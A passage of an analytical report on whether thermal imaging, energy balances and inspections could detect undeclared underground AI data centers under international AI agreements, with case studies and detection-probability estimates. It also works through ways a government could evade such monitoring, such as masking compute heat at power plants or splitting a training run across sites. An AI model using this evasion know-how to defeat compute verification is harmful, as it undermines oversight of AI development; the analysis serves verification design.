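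Liquid cooling matters more for the Lefdal mine's future capacity. CleanTechnica reported racks of up to 50 kilowatts there in 2018. BeBeez reports that the mine now supports 300 kilowatts per rack with direct liquid cooling, enough for a Vera Rubin rack, and is designing for 400. At 300 kilowatts each, about 330 racks would use 100 MW. The grid connection and cooling from the fjord would then limit a mine of this size before space did.

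Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* claims that all the heated water goes to a nearby salmon farm, but Data Centre Magazine's *Norwegian Data Centre Industry* (2022) described the same project as a plan and estimated that it would save the farm 12 MW of power capacity. A farm that needs about 12 MW could take most of the heat from a 10 MW data center, but only about an eighth of what the twelve heat exchangers can remove.

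### An underground lake in Pennsylvania

Iron Mountain, a document-storage company, runs a data center in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the heat goes into water inside the mine. *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, from the US Department of Energy's Better Buildings Solution Center, describes pumps that lift water from an underground reservoir through heat exchangers and return it warm. The system started in 2013, and the company enlarged it in 2015.

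The page claims an "unlimited run time of cool water" and a water temperature that is consistent all year, but whether the temperature stays constant depends on the load. The Better Buildings Solution Center gives the reservoir's area as 35 acres (14 hectares), while Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* gives it as 100 acres (40 hectares). Neither gives a depth. If the water is 3 meters deep, the reservoir holds between 0.4 and 1.2 million cubic meters. If no heat escaped, the full 15.5 MW would warm it by 10 °C in two to five weeks, and 1 MW would warm it by 6 to 18 °C in a year.

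The rock would absorb only a little of the heat. If the water stayed 5 °C warmer than before, the rock beneath it would take up 0.3 to 0.8 MW over the first year and less each year after that. A reservoir at a steady temperature must therefore lose its heat another way or receive very little. The most likely route is groundwater that seeps into the mine and drains out again. If that water warmed by 10 °C, removing 1 MW would take about 2,000 cubic meters a day, which is a plausible flow for an old mine. An inspector could check this where the water leaves the mine.

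In 2018 Iron Mountain added a chiller plant on the surface that uses cold outdoor air in winter. The Better Buildings Solution Center says the plant improved reliability and efficiency, and does not mention any warming of the lake. The plant still gives the heat a second way out, one that is visible above ground. Iron Mountain's load is not public, but Data Center Frontier's *Iron Mountain Lands 2.4 MW Lease at Pa. Underground Data Center* suggests the scale, since a single lease of that size was news.

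### Selling the heat to a city

Some Nordic operators send server heat into district heating, a network of hot-water pipes that warms many buildings from shared plants. The best-known underground example is in a wartime bomb shelter under Helsinki's Uspenski Cathedral. Data Center Knowledge's *Helsinki's Underground Data Center* (2011) describes a 2 MW facility that used cold seawater for cooling and a heat pump to make the servers' heat hot enough for the city's network. Its developers expected it to heat about 500 homes.

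The 2 MW figure was probably a capacity. ITPro Today's *Sea-Cooled Data Center Heats Homes in Helsinki* calls the hall a proof of concept, about a tenth the size of its planned 2,000-square-meter successor. At 200 square meters, 2 MW would mean 10 kilowatts per square meter, well above the 2 to 6 kilowatts that Green Mountain considers standard. The partners left the caverns when they scaled up, as the successor was to occupy a former electrical substation. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof has also sold the city's network heat from Pionen, a data center in a former civil-defense shelter under about 30 meters of granite.

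Much larger heat pump plants now exist above ground. pv magazine's *Large-scale heat pumps utilize excess heat from Microsoft data centers in Finland* (2026) reports that the Finnish energy company Fortum has started two near Helsinki that can supply up to 180 MW. In May 2026 they still drew heat from outdoor air, and Fortum had not yet connected them to two Microsoft data centers. The LUMI AI Factory in Kajaani, farther north, is due to start operating in the second half of 2027 and will supply heat to the town's heat pumps, according to LUMI's *CSC and Loiste advance utilisation of data center excess heat in Kajaani*.

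A heating network would need far more homes to absorb 100 MW of server heat from a buried site in summer than in winter. If the heat pumps deliver three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, 100 MW of server heat becomes 150 MW in the pipes. Fortum's two plants have enough capacity for that. In summer, homes need heat only for hot water, perhaps 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year each, or about a third of a kilowatt on average, so absorbing 150 MW would take more than 400,000 homes. At the winter ratio in Helsinki, 25,000 homes would be enough for 100 MW of server heat.

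Few cities have a network that large, so most operators would need another heat sink for part of the year. Fortum's plants can store 800 megawatt-hours, only about five hours of the output. Fish farms can also use only a limited amount of warm water. At Rennesøy, Green Mountain told the regulator that it had not yet found a workable arrangement with a buyer for its heat.

A heating network also spreads the heat over thousands of buildings that would have been warm anyway, so a thermal image of the city might show nothing new. The heating company, however, would know how much heat it received and roughly where it came from, and would burn less fuel in its own boilers.

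### Whether any site relies on rock alone

Every site described here with a capacity above a few megawatts sends its heat outside. Rennesøy and Lefdal use fjord water, and Boyers uses a surface plant. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, uses outdoor air to cool a data center in hillside tunnels in Guizhou, planned for about 300,000 servers. If each server used 300 to 500 watts, the full site would release 90 to 150 MW of heat. Removing that heat with dry air alone would take roughly as much airflow as several large mines use.

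The rock around an underground data center can absorb very little of the servers' heat, although marketing material sometimes suggests that the mountain does the cooling. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) credits the rock at Lefdal with "thermal mass moderating temperature fluctuations," which may be true of the air in a tunnel. At Rennesøy, the walls and roofs of the six halls might have 50,000 square meters of rock surface. If that surface warmed by 30 °C, it would absorb about 1.2 MW over the first 90 days, or 7% of the site's capacity, and much less after years of operation. The concrete buildings that house the servers inside the halls also keep much of the heat from reaching the rock.

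These examples agree with the granite calculations and the heater test at Yucca Mountain that rock alone could cool only very small sites. They also show that removing more than 10 MW of heat from inside a mountain is routine when cold water is nearby. The equipment at Lefdal comes close to 100 MW, but the evidence for continuous operation at that scale comes from buried reactors.

### What a thermal image could test

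None of these companies tried to hide its heat. Customers can look up the addresses, and Green Mountain's generator stacks stand in the open. The sites therefore aren't evidence of how well a government could hide an underground data center, but they are known heat sources that can be used to test detection methods.

Rennesøy would make a good test because the permit caps its output. By the heat balance used for the Younggwang power station, 14 MW could keep at most about 0.24 square kilometers of sea 2 °C warmer, and only in calm water with the warm layer at the surface. Mixing shrinks the plume quickly. Once the discharge has mixed into 25 times its own volume, a flow of about 9 cubic meters a second, it is only 0.4 °C warmer than the deep water it came from. Landsat would probably miss the plume on most days, but HotSat-2 might detect the warm water near the outfall.

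Detection would depend as much on the season as on the sensor. The discharge leaves at about 18 °C. In late summer, the fjord's surface is nearly that warm, and the deep water is saltier and heavier, so the discharge might sink out of sight. In February, when the surface is at perhaps 5 °C, the discharge would be about 13 °C warmer than the water around it. Comparing a thermal image from a clear winter night with the site's flow records would show how much of a known 14 MW of heat a satellite can detect. The depth of the outfall would also affect the result, but the permit does not state it.

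The regulator gave Green Mountain until August 1, 2026, to submit a program for investigating how its cooling water affects the fjord. The permit lists plant and animal life, oxygen and nutrients as examples of what to examine. If the company also records temperatures at several depths and distances, the study would provide measurements of the plume from a working underground data center, with a known upper limit on the heat discharged.

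## Compute heat mixed with the heat of power plants and factories

A data center can mask its heat by adding it to the discharge of a much larger heat source nearby. Observers already expect that discharge to be warm, and the data center leaves no separate plume to measure. The Soviet centrifuge plant at Novouralsk had this cover in 1964 because it stood beside a uranium plant that used far more power. A buried data center near a power station or steelworks could have the same cover.

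### A hundred megawatts beside a reactor

A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity produces about 3,000 MW of heat and rejects the remaining 2,000 MW, in line with the ratio in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Got Water?* (2008). If computers on the site use 100 MW of that electricity, they turn it into heat there. The site then rejects 2,100 MW of heat, 5% more, and exports 900 MW of electricity instead of 1,000 MW.

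Heat measurements alone would probably miss the extra 5%. If the plant pumps 48 cubic meters of river water a second and warms it by 10 °C, the computers would increase the warming to 10.5 °C. A fine-grained thermal image shows the rise only to within about a degree. Even an inspector who measured flow and temperature at the outlet to within 10% could be off by 200 MW, twice the heat from the computers.

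The weather affects the discharge temperature more than the computers do. A river can easily be 20 °C warmer in August than in January, which is forty times the half degree that the computers add. Comparing the outlet with the intake removes most of this effect, but the plant's output also varies a little with the seasons. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooling Power Plants* reports that a plant in Turkey would generate about 1% more on the Black Sea than on the Mediterranean, where the water is 5 °C warmer. At that rate, a 20 °C swing would change the example plant's exports by about 40 MW, so warm water could explain less than half of a 100 MW shortfall.

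Changes in the reactor's load are harder to separate from the computers' heat. At 95% of full power, the reactor would reject 100 MW less heat, so the total with the computers running would be the normal 2,000 MW. But electricity exports would be 850 MW, so reducing the heat signal this way would widen the gap in the electricity.

An observer has a better chance of detecting the computers' heat when the reactor is shut down for refueling. Most power reactors stop for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel. A day after shutdown, the fuel in this reactor would give off only about 14 MW, so computers that kept running on grid power would produce most of the heat leaving the site. However, a 90-day run can fit between two refuelings, and a station with several reactors rarely stops them all at once.

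### Fuel, heat and exports must agree

The energy balance for the whole site is

F = E + Q,

where F is the heat released by the fuel, E the electricity exported and Q the heat leaving by water, chimney or ventilation. A power plant turns a nearly constant share of its fuel heat, η, into electricity it can sell. The gap between expected and actual exports,

G = ηF − E,

is therefore the power that something on the site is using.

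An inspector with access to a reactor's records can calculate this gap quite accurately. Operators work out F from the flow of feedwater, the water the plant turns into steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Types of Power Uprates*, better flow meters let a plant raise its licensed power by less than 2%. If F is uncertain by 2%, expected exports are uncertain by about 20 MW. A 100 MW gap is five times that uncertainty, but a 10 MW data center would not stand out.

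A monitor who has only grid data doesn't know F, so the operator could explain exports of 900 MW by saying that the reactor is running at 90% power. At that power the reactor should reject 1,800 MW of heat, but the site is rejecting 2,100 MW, which is 300 MW, or 17%, more. An inspector measuring at the outlet would probably notice the difference, but an analyst relying on images probably would not, because estimates from images can be wrong by a quarter or more.

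The same comparison works better at fossil-fuel plants, which put less heat into their cooling water. The table uses round efficiency figures for 1,000 MW plants.

| Plant | Normal heat in cooling water | Increase from 100 MW of computers | Excess over the heat that 900 MW of exports explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 33% efficient | 2,000 MW | 5% | 300 MW (17%) |
| Coal, 40% efficient | 1,250 MW | 8% | 225 MW (20%) |
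| Gas with a steam turbine, 58% efficient | 520 MW | 19% | 150 MW (32%) |

Coal is also the easiest fuel to observe. To power the computers and still export 1,000 MW, a coal plant would need about 900 more tonnes a day, roughly one extra trainload every eleven days. Gas arrives by pipe, where satellites can't observe it, though the supplier meters it. Coal and gas plants also change their output with demand, so a monitor must compare fuel and electricity exports over the same hours.

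### A New York gas plant that turned to computing

A 107 MW power station in Torrey, New York, provides real figures for this calculation. Greenidge Generation restarted the plant on gas in 2017 to sell electricity to the grid, tried bitcoin mining there in 2019, and expanded the mining in 2020. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) reproduces the company's yearly emissions and electricity figures. The last two columns below use emissions as a stand-in for fuel and divide them by the electricity sent to the grid and by all the electricity generated.

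| Period | Sent to grid (MWh) | Used by computers (MWh) | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per MWh sent to grid | Tonnes per MWh generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 170,297 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 2018 | 203,918 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 2019 | 61,232 | 7,812 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 2020 | 215,588 | 132,215 | 1.74 | 0.99 |
| January–June 2021 | 76,486 | 112,474 | 2.56 | 0.95 |

Emissions per megawatt-hour generated stayed nearly level, but emissions per megawatt-hour sent to the grid more than doubled, because by early 2021 the computers were using 55% of the electricity. The computers drew about 26 MW on average, a quarter of the reference case. The emissions seem to include those from producing and delivering the gas, which doesn't affect the comparison.

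In 2019, however, the computers used 11% of the electricity, about the share that 100 MW would take from a 1,000 MW plant. The ratio was only 4% higher than in 2017. The plant ran at about 8% of its capacity that year, and its fuel use per megawatt-hour varied by about a tenth from year to year. Annual totals from a plant that starts and stops often can hide a diversion of this size. A reactor that runs steadily for months would give a better baseline.

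The town had authorized Greenidge's computers, and the company was not hiding them. But the state's environmental regulator had issued the original air permit on the understanding that the plant would sell its electricity to the grid. The regulator asked for the breakdown in June 2021, about two years after the mining trial. The company replied that it had made no physical changes to the equipment that produced the emissions. Emissions in 2020 were well below the permit's annual limit, so checking them against the limit would not have raised an alarm. City & State's *Finger Lakes cryptomining operation is inconsistent with climate law, state finds* (2022) reports that the regulator attributed the increase mainly to the plant's change of purpose. The regulator refused to renew the permit in 2022. The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine* (2025) reports that a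 new permit lets the plant supply both the grid and its own data center.

### Subtracting known users from a whole grid

A monitor can apply the same arithmetic to a region by adding up the power stations' output and subtracting every known user. CIA economists tried this in the 1950s to estimate how much power Soviet atomic plants in the Urals were using. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes a second approach by his colleague Charles Reeves, who had identified the Siberian station's turbine. Reeves started from a magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals grid. A board on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them, but the censor had covered the names. Reeves spent about five months matching the board with more than a hundred press and technical references, prisoners' reports and balloon photographs.

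In April 1959 he estimated that the uranium plant at Novouralsk was receiving 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. U-2 photographs that July showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. He also found that an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was using up to 100 MW, as much as the reference case. The complex turned out to be a factory and store for nuclear weapons.

His method could find a separate load of 100 MW, but the error at Novouralsk was 150 MW, so a 100 MW data center on that site could have gone unnoticed. A gap in the power figures also doesn't show what caused it. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes a search of satellite photographs for new industries that might account for the large power supply there. The search "proved fruitless," at least in cloud-free areas.

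### Smelters, steelworks and heating networks

Most factories buy electricity, so a monitor has to compare their energy use with what they make. The figures here are typical engineering values.

An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so one that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW continuously. Roughly half of that stays in the metal as chemical energy, and the rest leaves as heat, mostly through the air above the halls. Adding 100 MW of computers would raise the heat by about half and the power demand by a quarter, so the smelter would not hide them well. If it instead shut down a quarter of its production to free the power, its electricity bill would look normal, but it would make about 15,000 fewer tonnes of aluminum over 90 days. That shortfall might show up in shipping and customs records.

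A large steelworks offers much better thermal cover. One that makes 5 million tonnes a year from iron ore uses about 3 GW, mostly as coal, and sheds about 2 GW as heat from furnaces, coke ovens, cooling water and often its own power station. Adding 100 MW of compute heat would raise that by about 5%, as at the nuclear plant. The energy balance is also harder to check, because the steelworks burns its own waste gases and energy use per tonne varies between steelworks by far more than 5%. A plant that melts scrap in an electric arc furnace is easier to check, because the furnace draws heavy power for less than an hour and then pauses, and a constant compute load would show on the utility's meter during the pauses.

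Constant heat is less distinctive at power plants and factories than elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that thermal images could identify data centers because their temperature may stay in a narrow range all day. This helps distinguish a data center from an office building, but less so from a smelter, which also runs around the clock.

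Adding data center heat to a heating network creates the opposite discrepancy, because the heating plant burns less fuel than the delivered heat would require. Two reactors at Haiyang, in China, heat 30 million square meters of buildings. Those buildings might need 1,200 MW in cold weather, so another 100 MW from a data center would equal about 8% of that. The share would be much larger in summer, when the network needs far less heat.

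### Declared data centers beside power plants

Companies in the United States now openly build data centers next to power plants. Amazon planned a 960 MW campus at Susquehanna, a 2,475 MW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with its power commitments rising in 120 MW steps, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. The campus is connected directly to the plant. Its existing agreement allowed it to take 300 MW, and the federal energy regulator refused to allow more, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. At 300 MW, the campus would use 12% of the plant's output and add about 6% to the heat the site gives off, close to the figures in the worked example.

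In June 2025 the plant's owner, Talen, changed the arrangement. Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW to Amazon's data centers across Pennsylvania, according to POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. The plant will send its output to the regional grid, and a utility will deliver it. The companies scheduled the switch for the refueling stop in spring 2026. Under such an arrangement, the plant exports everything it generates, so its fuel use matches its exports even if a data center next door uses hundreds of megawatts. A monitor would have to look for the load in the utility's sales records instead.

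Mixed power sources make the check even harder. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026) describes a data center that Google and the developer Intersect plan to supply from wind farms, solar panels, storage and gas generators totaling more than 1 GW. Wind and sunlight leave no fuel records, so a monitor would have to estimate the expected output from the weather and the equipment on the site. The error in that estimate would be much larger than the 2% possible at a reactor.

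These projects also leave public records long before any computer runs. Talen wanted to sell power from its 1,504 MW Montour gas plant to a data center nearby, but in February 2026 the county refused to rezone the farmland, according to Good (2026). A government that builds in secret would not hold such a vote. As more declared data centers are built beside power plants, a computer hall there also looks less unusual.

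### Whether a factory hides computers better than a mountain

Teague and colleagues think evasion would be easier in an ordinary-looking industrial building than in a cavern, because the computers can arrive in ordinary shipments, nobody would remark on the staff coming and going, and there is little construction to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) support part of this argument in *How to Catch a GPU*. They note that a utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants look similar on a meter. So do bitcoin mines, of which the US government has identified 137, some drawing up to 500 MW.

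Cooling equipment is normally a better clue than power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a hall of 2,000 square meters, enough for 10 MW of computers, would therefore look odd unless it stood next to a power station or a chemical works. They also cite a computer program that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. That result is weak evidence about masking, because the analysis covers facilities that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to hide.

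One argument against hiding a data center's heat at a power plant or factory is that these sites are already watched. There are far fewer large power stations, smelters and steelworks than mountains, and analysts know where most of them are. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, SatVu plans to monitor blast furnaces, cement kilns and power plants with repeated thermal images. In most countries without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors already visit power reactors to account for the fuel. Emissions regulators, grid operators and customs offices also collect figures that have to agree with one another. A remote bunker with its own generators avoids the grid's meters, but it still needs fuel and gives off all its heat in a place where observers expect none.

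Which argument is stronger depends on what information the monitor can get. If the monitor has only satellite images, a large power station or steelworks hides 100 MW better than any lake or air shaft, because an extra 5% of heat is well below the measurement error. With reliable records of fuel, exports and production, the same site is one of the easier ones to check. But the suspected government would supply most of those records. The monitor could check some of them against outside sources, such as neighboring countries' meters on cross-border power lines or foreign fuel suppliers' sales records.

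Access to the site would make forged records less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors borrow the IAEA practice of comparing a building with its declared design, to look for hidden rooms that could hold computers. It also expects infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. At a power plant, inspectors could begin in the switchyard, where a 100 MW load needs its own transformers and heavy cables, and check that every outgoing line leads to the grid or to a declared user.

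## From a warm spot to a finding of violation

Inspectors in a power plant's switchyard already know which site they suspect. A monitor who expects heat to reveal an unknown site relies on a longer argument, with five premises:

1. A buried data center must get rid of its heat.
2. The heat reaches the surface while the computers are running.
3. A sensor registers it.
4. An analyst notices it among everything else that is warm.
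5. The analyst correctly attributes it to an undeclared data center.

Heat exposes the site only if all five premises hold. If the computers certainly give off heat, and each of the other four premises has an 80% chance of holding once those before it do, the chance of exposure is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, but a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely.

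### Where the argument is weakest

Computers give off the energy they use as heat, but a dangerous training run need not use 100 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If both trends continued, a capability that took 100 MW for 90 days to reach would take about 21 MW over the same period a year later and 4 MW the year after that. Developers who want the most capable systems use these gains for larger runs, so the biggest sites keep growing. But inspectors enforcing an agreement that capped capability at a fixed level would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

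At 100 MW, the heat almost always reaches the surface during the run, unless a thick aquifer absorbs it. At 10 MW, a large water-filled cavern could also hold the heat until the run ends.

Whether a sensor detects the heat depends mostly on where it comes out. Detection is hardest at large rivers, open coasts and dry air shafts.

An analyst can notice a warm spot only where somebody has looked, and the sharpest images exist only for places that a customer has asked HotSat-2 to photograph.

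A warm spot is hardest to attribute to a data center where something else, such as a steelworks, already gives off heat. Even at an isolated site, heat is evidence of power use but little evidence of computing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's caution that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, or how much. For a hum from the seabed, Teague and colleagues would examine the sound's pattern, whether its source stays in one place, and whether any declared installation is there. An analyst can ask the same questions about a warm spot. The answers would rule out passing ships and sunlit rock but could not distinguish computers from an unreported factory.

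### What verification proposals claim about heat

The most optimistic claim comes from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat, which is difficult to mask. This supports the premise that a site must get rid of its heat but leaves the other four open. Their table of evasion techniques includes putting a data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. They also cite satellite monitoring of China's Lop Nur nuclear test site as a precedent, but those images showed tunneling and drilling, not heat.

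*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of infrared satellites as "High," with less than a year needed to put them to use. The rating means there are no major technical hurdles. It does not measure how many hidden sites the satellites would find, and the paper describes most of its ratings as low-confidence. Its entry on infrared lists only Wasil and colleagues as earlier work, so its endorsement is not independent of theirs.

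The same paper recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. A state with the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, and could disguise any distinctive features of the cooling. The paper also lists geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but notes that these may not distinguish a data center from other digging.

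*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite and aerial images, including infrared, as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are those that cover too little or that a determined government could clearly get around. Still, a buried site costs more than an ordinary one and needs more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even under pessimistic assumptions. That conclusion is about whole verification systems, so it could be right even if heat contributed very little.

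None of these proposals appears to calculate how much of a buried site's heat would reach the surface, or how much of that a satellite would detect. Newer work has not done this for buried sites either. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals and found satellite surveillance in six, but they counted visual and infrared images as one method. Their own estimate of what satellites can find relies on recognizing outdoor cooling equipment. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues calculated the warming at the surface, but for pods on the seabed.

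### The chance of a clear view

Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over a site every 8 days, or about eleven times in a 90-day run, and cloud blocks the view on some of those passes. If each pass has a chance c of clear sky, the chance of at least one clear view in n passes is

P = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

With a 40% chance of clear sky on each pass, the chance of at least one clear view in eleven passes is 1 − 0.6¹¹, or 99.6%. One view is rarely enough to show that a spot stays warm, so the table also gives the chance of at least three, which is a reasonable minimum.

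| Passes with clear sky | Clear views expected in 90 days | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three | Average wait for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 69% | 9% | 240 days |
| 25% | 2.8 | 96% | 54% | 96 days |
| **40%** | **4.4** | **99.6%** | **88%** | **60 days** |
| 60% | 6.6 | over 99.9% | 99% | 40 days |

The 25% row matches the share of archived images of southern Ohio that Bernstein could use, though he also rejected some for reasons other than cloud.

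These figures assume that the weather on each pass is independent of the weather on the others, which is false in a place with a dry season and a wet season. If skies were clear on 70% of passes for half the year and on 10% for the other half, the average would still be 40%. But for a run that fell entirely within one season, the chance of at least one clear view, averaged over the two seasons, would be about 84%, because a run in the wet season would often go unseen.

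The time detection takes matters as much as its probability. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, that detecting a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. If the sky is clear 40% of the time, the third clear view comes on average two months into a three-month run. The monitor would still have to rule out innocent explanations and arrange an inspection.

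### Why a clear view is not a detection

A clear view only means that the satellite could see the ground. If s is the chance that the site's warmth stands out in a clear image, the chance of detecting it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − cs)ⁿ.

With c at 40% and n at eleven, the chance of detection is 91% if s is 50% and 20% if s is 5%. If the heat goes into a river large enough to dilute it below the sensor's limit, both s and the chance of detection are close to zero, even when the sky is clear.

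Repeated views help less than the formula suggests, because whatever hides the heat on one pass usually hides it on the next. Averaging images reduces only random error, and cutting that error from 0.4 °C to 0.1 °C would take sixteen clear images, but a 90-day run yields about four.

A monitor who finds nothing should therefore ask how likely the search was to find anything. Suppose the monitor put the chance of a hidden site at 10% before searching. A blank result should lower that to about 1% if s is 50%, but only to about 8% if s is 5%.

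### How false alarms grow with the area searched

A territory of 1 million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, contains 100 million Landsat thermal pixels. If random errors follow a bell curve and an analyst flags every pixel more than three standard deviations too warm, the analyst will flag about 135,000 by chance in a single set of images. Repeating the test removes nearly all of these, because fewer than one pixel would be flagged by chance in each of three separate sets.

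Repeating the observations doesn't rule out hot springs, small factories, heated greenhouses or dark slopes that face the sun, because they are warm every time. Their number grows in proportion to the area searched. The next table assumes that the list of sites to inspect contains one unexplained, persistent warm spot for every 10,000 square kilometers, plus one real hidden site, and that inspectors visit sites from the list at random. The true rate of unexplained warm spots could be much higher or lower.

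| Area searched | Warm spots to explain | Chance that three inspections include the real site | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km² | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 km² | 11 | 27% | 64% |
| 1 million km² | 101 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 million km² | 1,001 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Searching a whole country the size of China or the United States would therefore produce far more suspicious warm spots than inspectors could visit. Inspectors would start with those near large power lines, new roads or groups of air shafts, and compare each with declarations and older images.

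They would also use information from others. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international inspectors look for secret nuclear sites using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that the IAEA has often learned of violations this way. A tip that narrows the search to 10,000 square kilometers helps a thermal search more than a better sensor would, because it removes almost all the false alarms before anyone looks at an image.

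Heat can also help inspectors once they arrive. Wasil and colleagues note that an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers. In an area that large, a warm outfall or a group of warm shafts would give the team a place to start.

### One run spread over several sites

A government could also divide a training run among several smaller sites linked by a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 chips split among 20 data centers. It assumes that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter a government. Splitting the run doesn't reduce the total heat, and any loss of efficiency adds to it.

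If each of m sites has the same independent chance q of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. With ten sites and a 15% chance of discovery for each, a monitor has an 80% chance of finding at least one. A government that faced an 80% chance of discovery with one large site would therefore lower that chance by splitting the site into ten only if each small site were less than 15% likely to be found.

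Heat may well fall below that level. A 10 MW site would warm a 1-square-kilometer lake by less than Landsat's design limit. The sites may also go undetected for the same reason, in which case a monitor who misses one will probably miss them all. But finding one could lead inspectors to the rest through shared suppliers, staff and network links.

There are also more data centers that a smaller site could be mistaken for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit for finding undisguised sites rests on one analysis, in which the data centers the computer program missed were 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Epoch AI told 404 Media that many data centers under 100 MW could together provide a significant amount of AI computing.

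One of the smaller sites might not be a violation by itself, even if a monitor found it. A site with 5,000 chips could fall below the size that an agreement required parties to report, while the training run across all the sites exceeded the agreement's limit. The monitor would then need other evidence that the sites worked together, because thermal images can't show this.

Chip tracking can at least put an upper limit on the total heat. After tracing chips to their owners, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may remain unaccounted for. At 1.5 kW each, these would release 1,500 MW of heat, fifteen times the reference case, however many sites they were spread across.

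### How much uncertainty to accept

In 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning all nuclear tests and faced a similar problem. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so some events would need an inspection on the ground. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. The table of false alarms uses these two numbers.

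Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures that seismologists had derived. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two governments disagreed about procedures and treaty language as well. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

Opponents of a full ban also raised the possibility of cavity decoupling, in which a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The physics was sound, but how useful it would be to a cheater depended on the geology, the digging and the other evidence the work would leave. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the trick and the consequences of being caught. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear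 verification to argue that the science limited the range of reasonable positions without settling which was right.

Arguments about buried data centers could go the same way. An opponent of an agreement could correctly point out that a large river can hide 100 MW from a satellite. A supporter could reply that few mountains are next to such a river, that a 100 MW site needs a power supply and a lot of digging, and that a thermometer in the water near the outlet would find the heat. Neither argument settles whether an 80% chance of catching a 100 MW site is good enough, or whether a 20% chance of catching a 10 MW site matters at all. Analysts can estimate these chances, but governments have to decide which risks and how many false accusations they will accept.

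The comparison with nuclear tests is imperfect. An explosion is over in an instant, while a data center gives off heat for months, so a monitor who misses it one week can look again the next. But under a test ban, any confirmed nuclear test is a violation, whereas a buried hall full of computers may be doing something the agreement allows.

Inspections would also be hard for states to accept because many underground sites are military. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities for this reason. A state that refuses to let inspectors into a mountain may be hiding computers or protecting a command post. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat refusal as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules can. The parties could then act on a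 warm spot whose source they had not identified. But each side could also demand entry to the other's bunkers on weak thermal evidence, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be.

Daley recommends that rival governments test their detection methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He wants evasion scenarios agreed in advance, results independently replicated and ranges of uncertainty published. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system, but he thinks AI is moving too fast to wait that long. A joint test of thermal detection could be much quicker because it could use existing, known heat sources such as the Rennesøy data center.
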